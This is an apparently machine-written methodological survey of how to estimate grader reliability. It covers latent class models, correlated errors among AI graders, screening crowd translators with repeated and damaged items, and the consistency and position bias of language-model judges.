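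Yes-or-no judgments from two graders give three independent facts, which are too few to estimate five unknowns (two error rates for each grader and the share of items for which the right answer is yes). Statisticians can solve this by using two groups of items. Gastwirth and Sinclair did so for 411 American burglary and car theft trials from the 1950s, for which researchers had recorded both the jury's verdict and the judge's. They assumed that judges' error rates were the same for both crimes, and so were juries', but that the share of guilty defendants could differ. This gives six facts and six unknowns (four error rates and two shares).

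Researchers estimated that juries acquitted 19% of guilty defendants and that judges would have acquitted 1%. They estimated that judges would have convicted 0% of innocent defendants, but the standard error was 40 percentage points, so the data contained almost no information about that rate. The estimates also depend on judges and juries making independent errors, but both heard the same evidence, and misleading evidence could easily have led both to the same wrong verdict.

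Even if the panel is large enough, rare labels can make one row of a confusion matrix very uncertain. If 8% of 250 reports are flawed, only 20 reports can be used to estimate how often a grader detects flaws. For a grader who detects 80%, the standard error would be √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20), or about nine percentage points, even with a complete answer key. Without an answer key, the estimate can be much worse. Koukounari and colleagues simulated 250 patients, 8% of them infected, who took five tests and varied in how easy they were to diagnose. The average estimate of the share of infections a test detected ranged from 40 percentage points too low to 20 too high, depending on the test.

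An organiser with few flawed reports could collect more of them, or estimate a single accuracy for each grader instead of a full confusion matrix.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Organisers often use several language models as graders because a panel of people would be slow and expensive. These models tend to be trained on similar data with similar methods, so their errors may be far from independent.

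Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI graders. They estimate that the ten together provide about as much information as 3.5 independent graders. A standard formula for averages of correlated measurements gives the same figure:

effective number of graders = k / [1 + (k − 1) × correlation] = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5

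With a correlation of 0.21, any number of graders is worth at most 1 / 0.21, or about five, independent graders. The dependence was even stronger among the most accurate models, including models from different companies. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons between AI systems, the difference was statistically significant only when they ignored the shared errors.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a larger loss, with a panel of nine AI graders worth about two independent votes. The graders came from seven model families and judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, on three benchmarks with 100 human annotations for each item. The panel did not do meaningfully better than its best single member. Changing the instructions or the randomness of the models' answers made little difference.

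The effect on estimated accuracy depends on who shares the errors. The table applies a correlation of 0.21 to P, Q and R.

| Grader | True accuracy | Estimate if only Q and R share errors | Estimate if all three share errors equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Q | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| R | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

If all three graders are language models with similar weaknesses, the estimates still rank them correctly but overrate the weaker models. If P is a human expert and the other two are language models, the estimates rank the expert below Q. An organiser who used them to decide whose labels to trust would give more weight to Q than to the expert, who is the better grader.

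Shared errors also distort results when a language model grades other models' answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this on questions with known answers, using the most accurate model from each company or family as a grader. If a grader and another model both chose the same wrong answer, the grader marked it correct. Graders therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own company or family, and underrated more accurate ones.

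### Choosing graders with different training

Independence is more plausible when graders reach their verdicts by different methods. Koukounari and colleagues make the same point about medical tests that rely on different technologies. But using AI graders from different companies may not be enough, as the dependence between leading models shows.

Even a different kind of AI grader can make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two "decision models" from different vendors. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even at higher effort settings. The paper suggests several possible causes, including similar training, unstated conventions in the scoring rubrics and a tendency to avoid top grades, but its data could not separate them. Some of the apparent errors may also have been cases where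 the human raters disagreed.

Adding a single outsider to a panel can backfire, because the outsider is then in P's position. It is safer to include at least two graders from each background. As the example with S showed, this can reveal that some graders share errors, though not which background the errors come from.

### Modelling the dependence

If the organiser knows which graders are likely to share errors, they can include the shared error in the model. Three graders' agreement rates alone are not enough to estimate this model, because it has four unknowns (three accuracies and the shared error) and there are only three pairwise agreement rates.

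*Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues, 2023) tested the approach on simulated data. Each dataset had 500 people, half of them infected, and five tests. Four were blood tests that could share errors. The fifth was a bacterial culture whose errors were independent and which gave a false positive for only 1% of uninfected people.

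When the blood tests shared errors among infected people and the model ignored this, it wrongly attributed those errors to the culture, as happened with P. The model underestimated how often the culture correctly gave healthy people a negative result, and its 95% intervals contained the true figure less than 15% of the time. A model that allowed for the shared errors had good coverage, and it lost at most 2% in efficiency when the errors were really independent.

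A more general model allowed tests to share errors in both infected and healthy people. Its estimates for the culture were less precise, and the fitting procedure raised warnings in 3% to 13% of runs. Treating the culture as perfectly accurate was worse than wrongly assuming that errors were independent.

These results support modelling dependence, but the researchers specified in the model that the four blood tests might share errors and that the culture did not share them. An organiser who grouped the wrong graders together would not get the same benefit.

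### Reporting results under several models

Researchers can fit several models to see how much their conclusions depend on the assumptions. Keddie and colleagues also used six models to reanalyse five tests for melioidosis, another bacterial infection, in 320 patients with fever in Thailand. Some estimates barely changed, but the estimated share of people without melioidosis who tested negative on one blood test differed by nine percentage points between two of the models.

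They also compared the predicted and observed numbers of patients with each combination of results. The models that linked only two of the blood tests predicted too few patients with five positive results or five negative ones. The model that fitted best allowed all four blood tests to share errors, in both infected and healthy people. An organiser can make the same check by counting unanimous verdicts, since graders who share errors will be unanimous more often than a model of independent errors predicts.

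Agreement between models doesn't guarantee that their estimates are accurate. In some of Koukounari and colleagues' simulations, three different models gave similar estimates that were all badly wrong. Models that agree may share a mistaken assumption, for example that there are only two classes. If the models' estimates differ, the organiser should report the range.

### Finding the answers for some of the items

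The most reliable remedy is to obtain correct answers for part of the set. Koukounari and colleagues repeated their simulations with the true infection status known for 20% or 50% of patients. In the small, low-prevalence samples, knowing 20% reduced the largest bias in the estimated detection rates from about 40 percentage points to 10. Having no known answers distorted these estimates far more than choosing the wrong model did. *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*, a summary from the US National Institutes of Health, describes a similar result from follow-up work by Albert and Dodd, in which even a small percentage of known answers made the estimates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence.

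Known answers also provide a simple test for shared errors. Suppose two graders choose between two labels, make independent errors, and are each right more than half the time on both kinds of item. They can't agree with each other more often than the less accurate one is right. Q and R agree on 80% of reports, but R is right about only 70%, so they must share errors. The AI graders in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* showed a similar pattern, agreeing with one another more than with the human labels. Any mistakes in the human labels may explain some of that gap.

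An organiser who can check only a few reports should start with those on which one grader disagrees with everyone else. Suppose, in the blind-spot example, a specialist examines ten of the reports on which P disagreed with all the other graders. The fitted model predicts that P will almost certainly be wrong about all ten, but on average P will be right about seven. These disputed reports aren't typical, so the organiser should also check a random sample, including some on which everyone agreed, before estimating anyone's overall accuracy.

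## How are the people who grade AI outputs tested?

Machine translation researchers have tested graders since the 2010s by mixing repeated and deliberately damaged translations into the graders' ordinary work. They had good reason to distrust human judgments. At WMT, an annual competition between translation systems, judges ranked different systems' translations of the same sentence, and some comparisons came up twice. From 2011 to 2014, kappa ranged from 0.41 to 0.58 for repeated comparisons by the same judge and from 0.26 to 0.40 for comparisons by different judges.

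### How direct assessment screened crowd workers

Yvette Graham and her colleagues developed a method called direct assessment, which WMT adopted in 2017. They recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. A worker saw one machine translation at a time together with a human translation of the same sentence, called the reference. The worker then moved a slider with 100 points to rate how well the machine translation expressed the reference's meaning. Each batch contained 100 translations:

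- 70 ordinary machine translations
- 10 exact repeats of machine translations from the same batch
- 10 damaged copies of other machine translations, from which a computer had deleted a string of words (four words from a ten-word translation, six from a 30-word one)
- 10 copies of the reference itself, which a careful worker should rate very highly.

At least 40 other translations came between an original and its repeat or damaged copy.

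For each worker, the researchers compared how far the score fell when a translation was damaged with how much it changed when a translation was repeated unchanged. They used a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which ranks all the differences by size and checks whether the falls rank higher than chance would explain. For one batch, this amounts to comparing each of the ten falls with each of the ten changes between repeats. A worker passes at the 5% level if the fall is larger in at least 73 of these 100 comparisons. Someone who clicks at random has about a 5% chance of passing.

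Like the CWS ratio, this test compares a worker's response to different items with their response to identical ones. It also uses the fact that the damaged copy is worse, which the ratio would ignore. But Grader D, who rewards only length, would pass easily, because deleting words shortens a translation.

Of the 319 workers who rated the meaning of Spanish-to-English translations, 94 passed the test. Of the 45 who did the same for English-to-Spanish, 21 passed. The researchers also checked whether a worker's scores for the repeated translations were higher or lower overall the second time. This check removed only two more workers, both from a separate task on fluency. It is weak because a worker who scored at random would usually pass, with scores about as high the second time as the first.

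The researchers still paid most of the workers who failed, since some may have tried hard but lacked the reading skills. They refused payment only when the scores were clearly automatic or extremely careless. When they offered higher pay in a pilot, a dollar or more per batch, they attracted many more workers whose scores were unusable.

### Graders who pass but rank systems badly

Graham and her colleagues tested the method on translation systems from 2012 and concluded that crowd workers could evaluate such systems if the quality control was good enough. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) used direct assessment, including the damaged translations, to support its claim that a system had matched professional translators. *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (2019) re-evaluated that work and reports 13,214 assessments by 131 workers.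 Only half of the assessments came from workers who passed the quality checks.

*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) objects that the evidence for crowd grading came from older systems and may not apply to better ones. This is a serious objection to screening workers with damaged items, because a worker who notices that a fifth of a sentence is missing may not notice which of two fluent translations gets a detail wrong. As systems improve, more of the work requires this finer judgment, which the test doesn't measure.

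*Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) compared WMT's crowd ratings with errors that professional translators had marked. The two methods correlated weakly and ranked the translation systems quite differently. Many automatic metrics (programs that score translations) already did better than the crowd.

A later experiment shows that careful screening doesn't remove the problem. In *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality*, Haq, Castilho and Graham (2025) had crowd workers rate German-to-English translations from WMT 2022. One group read the translations and another heard them in a computer voice. The researchers damaged translations by replacing words at random, so workers couldn't pass just by rating longer translations higher. Only 42 of the 225 readers and 48 of the 242 listeners passed. If all the readers who failed had been clicking at random, about ten of the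 42 who passed would also have been clicking at random and passed by chance.

In both groups, the workers who passed gave the lowest average score to a human translation, which Haq and colleagues think should have scored highest. They suggest that crowd workers prefer literal translations. The task also encourages this preference, because workers compare each translation with a reference, and a good human translator may word the sentence very differently.

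### What professional translators' repeated scores show

WMT began to favour professional translators over crowd workers in 2022. More recently it has used error span annotation, in which graders mark each error as minor or major and then give the translation a score from 0 to 100.

In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested changes to this method on English-to-Japanese translations. Two sets of professional translators scored every translation, including some duplicates, so the researchers could compare how much translators disagreed with themselves and with each other. In a small trial, they compared the standard method with a version that had clearer instructions, a tutorial and a description of what each range of scores means. In a larger trial with different translators, they varied how many translations of the same text appeared on the screen.

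The last column of the table estimates the share of the disagreement between translators that comes from momentary noise. This estimate is the square of the first average divided by the square of the second, and it assumes that both kinds of difference follow a bell curve.

| Method | Average difference, same translator | Average difference, two translators | Share due to noise |
|---|---|---|---|
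| Small trial: standard | 5.9 points | 15.9 points | 14% |
| Small trial: clearer instructions | 5.5 | 13.4 | 17% |
| Large trial: one at a time | 9.7 | 20.0 | 24% |
| Large trial: two at a time | 14.1 | 19.0 | 55% |
| Large trial: three at a time | 10.5 | 17.0 | 38% |
| Large trial: four at a time | 8.4 | 19.0 | 20% |

In five of the six rows, lasting differences between translators account for more of the disagreement than noise does. Having the same translator score everything twice would therefore help less than adding a second translator or agreeing on a standard. The small trial fits this explanation, because clearer instructions reduced the difference between translators by 2.5 points but hardly changed how much each translator disagreed with their own earlier scores.

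These figures may understate the noise. Translators saw all the translations of a document within a few screens and could change earlier scores, so some may have recognised the duplicates and given them matching scores.

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three translations at once. This was the fastest option, at 54 seconds per translated passage compared with 78 for one at a time, and it had the lowest disagreement between translators. But translators agreed with themselves slightly better when they saw one or four translations at a time.

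These professionals also scored two AI systems above the human translation in every layout of the large trial. A low rank for a human translation is therefore not always a sign of bad grading. However, the professionals judged systems from 2025, which were newer than the ones in Haq and colleagues' experiment.

### One expert per language

Some tasks have so few qualified graders that an organiser can find only one. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?*, Rios, Fischer and Ebling (2026) studied audio description, which tells blind and partially sighted people what is happening on screen. One professional describer graded German descriptions and another graded Italian ones. They saw three consecutive descriptions at a time, rated each from one to five stars and tagged its errors, without knowing whether a person or one of two AI systems had written it.

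The researchers repeated ten of these groups of three from each of the three sources, so each describer graded 90 descriptions twice. Kappa for the star ratings was 0.72 for the Italian describer and 0.80 for the German one. With 90 repeated ratings, each figure is uncertain by about 0.1 either way, so the difference could easily be chance.

The describers were much less consistent about why a description was bad. On average, only a little over half of the error tags a describer used on either occasion appeared on both. Kappa was between 0.66 and 0.74 for English-sounding wording but only 0.04 for gaps in context, which is close to chance. An organiser could rely on these describers' overall ratings, but not on their tags to count how often an AI system leaves a gap in context.

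Even the overall kappas may overstate reliability for some purposes. The German describer gave human descriptions an average of 4.1 stars and those from the two AI systems 2.4 and 2.0. Human descriptions were fairly easy to tell from AI ones, which probably accounts for much of the agreement. Kappa for the AI descriptions alone would be a better guide to how far to trust the comparison between the two systems.

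Repetition also couldn't show whether the describers were equally strict. The Italian describer never gave five stars and tagged 2.6 errors per description from the better AI system, compared with 1.1 for the German describer. Rios and colleagues suspect that the AI systems did write worse Italian, but with one describer per language they couldn't tell how much of the difference came from strictness.

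The German describer also gave one star to 32 samples from the professionally written script, explaining that they were translations of foreign dialogue rather than audio descriptions. The describer would probably have given them one star again on a second round, so repeat ratings wouldn't have revealed the problem. The researchers learned of it from the explanation and left the samples out.

### Reversed repeats and identical pairs

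Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked eight people to rate how similar two AI responses to the same question were, from 1 to 5. The graders first rated overall similarity. A day later, they rated the same pairs separately for meaning and for form, such as layout and writing style. Besides 33 or 34 ordinary pairs, each grader received eight test pairs:

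- three pairs that they had already rated, with the two responses in reverse order and at least 12 other pairs in between
- two pairs in which both responses were identical, which should get a 5
- three pairs with different meanings that the researchers had edited to share features such as headings and bullet points.

The graders gave the identical pairs a 5 in 46 of 48 ratings and a 4 in the other two. This shows that they were paying attention, but someone who gave every pair a 5 would also have passed. The reversed repeats are harder to pass by accident, and the table compares the results on them with agreement between graders.

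| | Overall | Meaning | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same grader: exact repeats | 16 of 24 | 19 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| Same grader: within one point | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Different graders: within one point | 78% | 82% | 84% |
| Different graders: Krippendorff's alpha | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.61 |

When graders rated the same pair of responses twice, they were most likely to give the same rating for meaning, but they agreed with each other least about meaning. Carelessness can't easily explain this. The graders seem to have had steady but different ideas of what it takes for two responses to mean the same thing. The evidence is thin, because each grader repeated only three pairs and may have remembered them after a gap of 12 pairs.

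The edited pairs were used to test for a halo effect. Graders rated them higher for form and lower for meaning than ordinary pairs on which an automatic measure found little similarity, so the graders could tell form from meaning. The edited pairs' overall ratings averaged 2.4, compared with 2.1 for the ordinary pairs. Shared formatting may therefore have raised the overall rating a little, though three pairs are too few to be sure.

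### Scoring AI systems with a confusion matrix for each grader

These studies test graders with special items, but *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) estimates each grader's errors from ordinary disagreements between graders. It applies Dawid and Skene's latent class model to AI responses whose true level may be, for example, incorrect, partly correct or correct. A mild starting assumption keeps the estimated error rates away from 0 and 1.

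The difference lies in how they use the result. Dawid and Skene's model is often used to pick the most probable label for each item. STABLEVAL keeps all the probabilities and gives the response partial credit:

credit = sum over levels of [probability of the level × value of the level]

Suppose a correct response is worth 1, a partly correct one 0.5 and an incorrect one 0. If the model gives a response a 60% chance of being correct and a 30% chance of being partly correct, the response's credit is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.75. Using only the most probable label would give the response a credit of 1. An AI system's score is the average credit of its responses.

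Bonagiri and colleagues compared this with majority voting on four existing sets of human labels. They repeatedly removed some graders at random and measured how much each system's rank varied. In the last two columns, 0 means the ranking never changed.

| Dataset | Graders | Agreement between pairs of graders | Systems whose rank differs from majority vote | Variation in rank, majority vote | Variation in rank, STABLEVAL |
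|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers (MT-Bench) | 65 | 53% | 0 of 6 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Abuse in chatbot conversations | 8 | 84% | 0 of 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy of news summaries | 169 | 77% | 0 of 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Medical summaries | 2 | 69% | 5 of 6 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

STABLEVAL made the ranking more stable only for the chatbot answers, where the systems finished in the same order as under majority voting. Their scores changed, though, with Vicuna-13B rising from 0.48 to 0.62 and GPT-4 from 0.79 to 0.85. Picking the most probable label instead of giving partial credit produced nearly the same score for Vicuna-13B (0.62), so its rise came from the confusion matrices.

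The chatbot data don't fit the model well, because the graders chose the better of two answers. Bonagiri and colleagues converted wins to "correct", ties to "partly correct" and losses to "incorrect". But a mediocre answer can beat a bad one and lose to a good one. If one grader saw the first comparison and another saw the second, both could be right, yet the model would count at least one of their labels as an error. The researchers tried other ways of converting ties and found that the ranking hardly changed, but this doesn't address the effect of which answer each one was compared with.

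For the medical summaries, the model estimated that one grader was 79% accurate and the other 65%. Two graders' labels aren't enough to determine two confusion matrices, so these estimates depend heavily on the starting assumptions. The estimates also changed the ranks of five of the six systems. An organiser with two graders should use a simple average and report how often they disagree.

In simulations where 40% of graders gave deliberately misleading labels, STABLEVAL's squared error in the systems' scores was about a third lower than majority voting's. With only three labels per response, its error was about a fifth higher. Picking the most probable label had the lowest error in every simulation. Majority voting still ranked the systems with at least 96.9% accuracy, so an organiser who only needs a ranking may gain little from the extra modelling.

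A stable ranking can also be wrong. If most graders reward length, removing a few graders at random won't change which system comes first. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes conditional independence and that the model could hide genuine minority views if it treats them as errors.

### When stable labels may come from an AI

People who are supposed to grade AI outputs themselves can instead have a language model do it. Screening for careless workers probably won't catch them, because a capable model can notice damaged text and give repeated items similar scores. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 33% to 46% of crowd workers on one writing task had used language models.

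Shvets suggests that unusually stable labels may be a sign of this. In the study, one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment with one of seven functions, such as "disruption" or "return". The expert did this three times for each myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Three language models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max, each did the same task ten times per myth.

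Between rounds, the expert mostly divided the myths in the same places but often changed the labels. Kappa between the expert's own rounds was 0.47 to 0.73 for the boundaries but only 0.17 to 0.29 for the labels, compared with 0.50 to 0.85 for the models' labels. In two of the myths, the expert often used much the same sequence of functions but started a function one step earlier or later, while the models usually started it in the same place.

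The models repeated the task almost immediately, while the expert waited months, which could explain why the expert's labels changed more. Shvets therefore relies on the gap in consistency between boundaries and labels, since both come from the same rounds. The expert's gap was large for all three myths, at 0.30 to 0.45. The models' gaps varied and were sometimes negative, but for one myth Gemini's gap (0.29) nearly matched the expert's (0.30).

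This is a very small study, with nine annotations from one expert. Shvets proposes testing a panel of experts next, because the pattern could be a habit of this one. The expert had also invented the seven categories and had only their names as guidance. Another expert with detailed definitions might give much more stable labels.

People's labels are sometimes as stable as the models' labels were here. The two audio describers' star ratings had kappas of 0.72 and 0.80, within the models' range. Although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison, these figures show why an organiser can't treat high self-agreement alone as evidence of cheating. A cheat could also avoid detection by using a different model each time. At most, unusual stability is a reason to ask a grader to explain some of their scores in a live conversation.

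Shvets's idea also conflicts with the view that an expert must be consistent. By that standard, the expert's changing labels are poor evidence of skill. Shvets replies that interpreting a myth has no correct answer and that the changes record how a person reads. This is reasonable for research on interpretation, but a grader whose answers change from month to month is less useful to an organiser who wants to know which of two medical reports is safer.

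### How often do researchers repeat items?

Shvets writes that researchers measure how well graders agree with themselves "far more rarely" than how well they agree with each other. The audio description and translation studies show that professionals can be tested for self-agreement, and each describer had to rate only 90 descriptions a second time. But in the medical studies of lung cancer analyses and genomics reports, each expert scored a given report only once.

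### A screening design for report graders

An organiser who needs to grade many AI-written reports could test each grader within a set of 100 judgments:

| Items | Judgments | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reports | 55 | These supply the scores that the organiser needs. |
| Exact repeats of 20 of them | 20 | How much do the grader's scores change? |
| Damaged copies of 10 others | 10 | Does the original get a higher score in at least eight of the ten pairs? |
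| Copies of 10 others with a different layout | 10 | Do the scores rise or fall on average? |
| Reports with known scores | 5 | Is the grader too strict or too lenient? |

The damage should resemble real mistakes and shouldn't always make the report shorter. The known scores could come from specialists who have checked those five reports thoroughly. The organiser should spread the test items over several sessions. The organiser should also ask for a short explanation of every very low score, since such explanations are how Rios and colleagues found out about the dialogue translations.

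Ten pairs and five known scores can reveal only large biases. If a grader's noise has a standard deviation of one point, the average effect of layout and the grader's average distance from the known scores would each have to be about 0.9 points to stand out from chance. Organisers can pool the layout results from all graders to detect a smaller bias that the whole panel shares.

It makes sense to exclude graders who don't notice the damage. But even a good grader, who prefers the better report in 90% of pairs, fails the test 7% of the time. Anyone who fails should therefore get ten new pairs before the organiser drops them. The second test reduces a good grader's risk of exclusion to about 0.5%, while a grader who guesses has an 11% chance of passing one of the two tests.

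Organisers can also help graders improve while they work. *Expanding FLORES+ Benchmark for more Low-Resource Settings* (2024) describes a translation project that mixed wrong translations in with the items to be graded and showed graders an emoji based on how many of the wrong ones they had rated too highly. This may help a grader who has lost concentration to refocus. But graders also learn from the emoji that some items are tests, and they may start looking for those.

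When graders pass but differ in noise, weighting their scores is usually better than excluding the noisier graders. Suppose two graders have no lasting biases, and their noise has variances of 1 and 4. The table shows the error variance of their combined score.

| Method | Error variance |
|---|---|
| Average both equally | 1.25 |
| Exclude the noisier grader | 1.00 |
| Weight them 80% and 20% | 0.80 |

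Averaging the two graders' scores equally is less accurate than using the better grader's score alone, but the noisier grader still adds useful information when given a small weight. Inaccurate noise estimates lead to poor weights, though. If both graders really had a variance of 1, weighting them 80% and 20% instead of equally would raise the error variance from 0.50 to 0.68. With 20 repeats each, one grader's estimated variance has to be about two and a half times the other's before the difference is significant, so the organiser should keep the weights equal below that ratio.

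When graders give the same report the same score each time but disagree with each other about what makes a good report, the organiser should ask them to explain their standards and choose one for everyone to use. Excluding graders or weighting their scores does not suit this kind of disagreement. If more than one standard is defensible, the organiser can report a separate average for each.

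## Are AI graders consistent, discriminating and right?

Repeat grading is much easier to organise with an AI grader than with people, because an AI grader can score a thousand reports twice without getting tired and has no memory of the first round if each request starts a new conversation. But the results are weaker evidence of expertise, because an AI grader can repeat its scores almost exactly whether or not they are any good.

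### Why exact repeats prove little

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, picking each from a list of possible continuations with different probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the picks are. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable continuation, so the same report and instructions should produce the same score. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The remaining changes probably come from tiny rounding differences in the provider's computers, which can change the pick when two continuations are almost equally probable.

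Even at temperature 0, a model's scores for long answers can vary a lot between runs. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 gave 60 physics essays marks out of 20, six times each, and only about 10% of the marks were identical across runs. It still ranked the essays in much the same order, with a rank correlation of about 0.85 between runs. A grader with a reliability of 0.85 could have a correlation of up to 0.92 with the truth, but the model's correlation with the human ranking was only about 0.1.

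AI graders can be highly consistent even at temperature 1. In *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026), graders at that setting agreed with their own repeated scores at a kappa of 0.89 to 0.97, and with human raters at a kappa of 0.56 to 0.75.

A model's score can also depend on details that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of its instructions. Like a human grader's stable habits, the effects of the wording cancel out when the organiser repeats an item with the same instructions. If the organiser changes the wording between rounds, they no longer cancel:

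expected squared difference = 2 × [V(wording) + V(item × wording) + V(noise)]

Here V(wording) covers changes in wording that shift every item's score, and V(item × wording) covers those that shift some items more than others. At temperature 0 the noise can be close to zero, which makes the CWS ratio for exact repeats very large even if the scores depend heavily on the wording. The same applies to the order and layout of the answers.

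*LLM Judges as Raters* tested 12 AI graders on student essays in Portuguese and English, and reworded the scoring instructions without changing their meaning. After the rewording, about 94% of pairs of graders kept the same order of strictness in Portuguese, but only 78% did in English. On the 1,000-point Portuguese scale, the strictest and most lenient graders were 219 points apart, although all the graders' scores correlated similarly with human scores (0.47 to 0.56). Averaging repeated scores made them steadier but not much more accurate, as expected when most of the error recurs each time a grader scores an essay.

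### Graders that favour a position

Organisers often show an AI grader two answers and ask which is better. Position bias is a tendency to prefer whichever answer appears in a particular place, for example the first. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, looked for it in 21 AI graders from nine providers, using about 541,000 judgments. They set the temperature to 0 and showed every pair of answers in both orders. They then calculated

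position bias = |share of verdicts for the answer in first place − 0.5|

Each answer appears once in each position, so the answers' quality cancels out. A grader that always chose the first answer would have the maximum bias of 0.5 and would also repeat every verdict.

Norman and colleagues also measured the flip rate, the share of pairs for which the verdict changed when they swapped the answers. To measure test-retest reliability, they had 17 of the graders judge the same pairs three to five times, with caching turned off so that the provider couldn't return a stored response. The table shows five of these graders. MT-Bench consists of 2,391 comparisons labelled with human preferences, while each of the 350 pairs in JudgeBench has an objectively correct choice.

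| Grader | Test-retest reliability, MT-Bench | Position bias, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Kappa with correct labels, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 19% | 37% | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12% | 22% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 4% | 2% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 4% | 2% | 0.88 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18% | 16% | 0.72 |

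Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the two highest test-retest reliabilities on MT-Bench and the two largest position biases. Norman and colleagues call this combination the "consistency-bias paradox". Someone choosing a grader by test-retest reliability alone would have picked Qwen 3 8B, which was one of the least accurate graders on JudgeBench.

The published bias figures are hard to interpret, though. If a grader always picks a winner, its position bias can't be more than half its flip rate, because the pairs that don't flip give each position one win. Qwen 3 8B's bias of 0.192 is about twice that limit. Ties may explain some of the reported bias. MT-Bench allows them, and if a tie counts as a verdict the first answer didn't win, ties push the first answer's share of wins below 0.5 even when the grader prefers neither position. The flip rate is more convincing evidence of position bias.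 Qwen 3 8B almost never changed a verdict when it saw the same pair in the same order, so most of its flips must have come from swapping the answers.

A grader's flip rate when the answers are swapped also tracks its accuracy more closely than its test-retest reliability does. In the published JudgeBench figures for the 17 graders, test-retest reliability has a correlation of 0.32 with kappa against the correct labels, or 0.60 without Qwen 3 8B. Flip rate has a correlation of −0.89 with kappa, so graders that flipped less tended to be more accurate. Part of this correlation is automatic, because a grader that changes its choice after a swap must be wrong in at least one of the two orders. The flip rate is still useful where there is no answer key, because the organiser can count flips without knowing which answer is correct.

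Percentage agreement can overstate how well an AI grader matches people. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human label on 85% of the MT-Bench pairs, excluding those that people called a tie, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third, but that would only reduce 85% to a kappa of 0.77. The rest of the gap probably comes from excluding ties from the 85%.

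A grader's ranking also depends on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, perhaps because predicting what people prefer is a different skill from recognising a correct answer. Norman and colleagues therefore recommend testing graders on both kinds of benchmark. Their results cover only one set of instructions, and they switched off or limited the step-by-step reasoning that some models normally do before answering.

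### Edits that should and shouldn't change the verdict

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) argues that how stable a grader is under irrelevant edits doesn't limit how well or badly it responds to relevant ones, so organisers have to test both. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents free software from the research organisation RAND that creates both kinds of test.

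The software takes answers with known labels and has a language model edit them. Some edits should leave the verdict unchanged:

- changing blank lines, spaces or indentation
- paraphrasing the answer
- making it longer or shorter without changing its content.

Another edit, the label flip, rewrites the answer so it deserves the opposite verdict. The software can also submit identical copies, create answers for each level of a scale, and alter records of AI agents at work. A person can accept, correct or reject each edit before the graders see it.

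Dev and colleagues tried the software on four graders and four benchmarks. PERSUADE contains school essays scored from 1 to 6. HarmBench and FORTRESS test whether AI systems give harmful answers, and AgentHarm does the same for agents that carry out multi-step tasks. The table shows how often each grader gave the expected score or verdict, averaged over the tests.

| Grader | PERSUADE | HarmBench | FORTRESS | AgentHarm |
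|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Opus 4.5 on AgentHarm) | 37% | 61% | 69% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 62% | 70% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 62% | 63% | 81% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 53% | 74% | 79% | 91% |

No grader did well on every benchmark. Llama 4 Maverick, the cheapest of the four, roughly matched or beat the others on each one. The figures for essays are low partly because essays are scored on a six-point scale and a grader that is one point off gets no credit.

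These percentages mix instability with disagreement. When an edit shouldn't matter, the expected verdict is the original label, so a grader that disagreed with that label from the start will fail even if it gives the same verdict every time. To isolate the effect of an edit, an organiser should compare the result for edited copies with the result for identical copies. The next table does this, averaging over the four graders.

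| Edit | PERSUADE | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (identical copies) | 38% | 68% | 83% |
| Spacing and indentation | 43% | 56% | 78% |
| Paraphrase | 60% | 72% | 58% |
| Longer version | 43% | 77% | 65% |
| Label flip | – | 63% | 50% |

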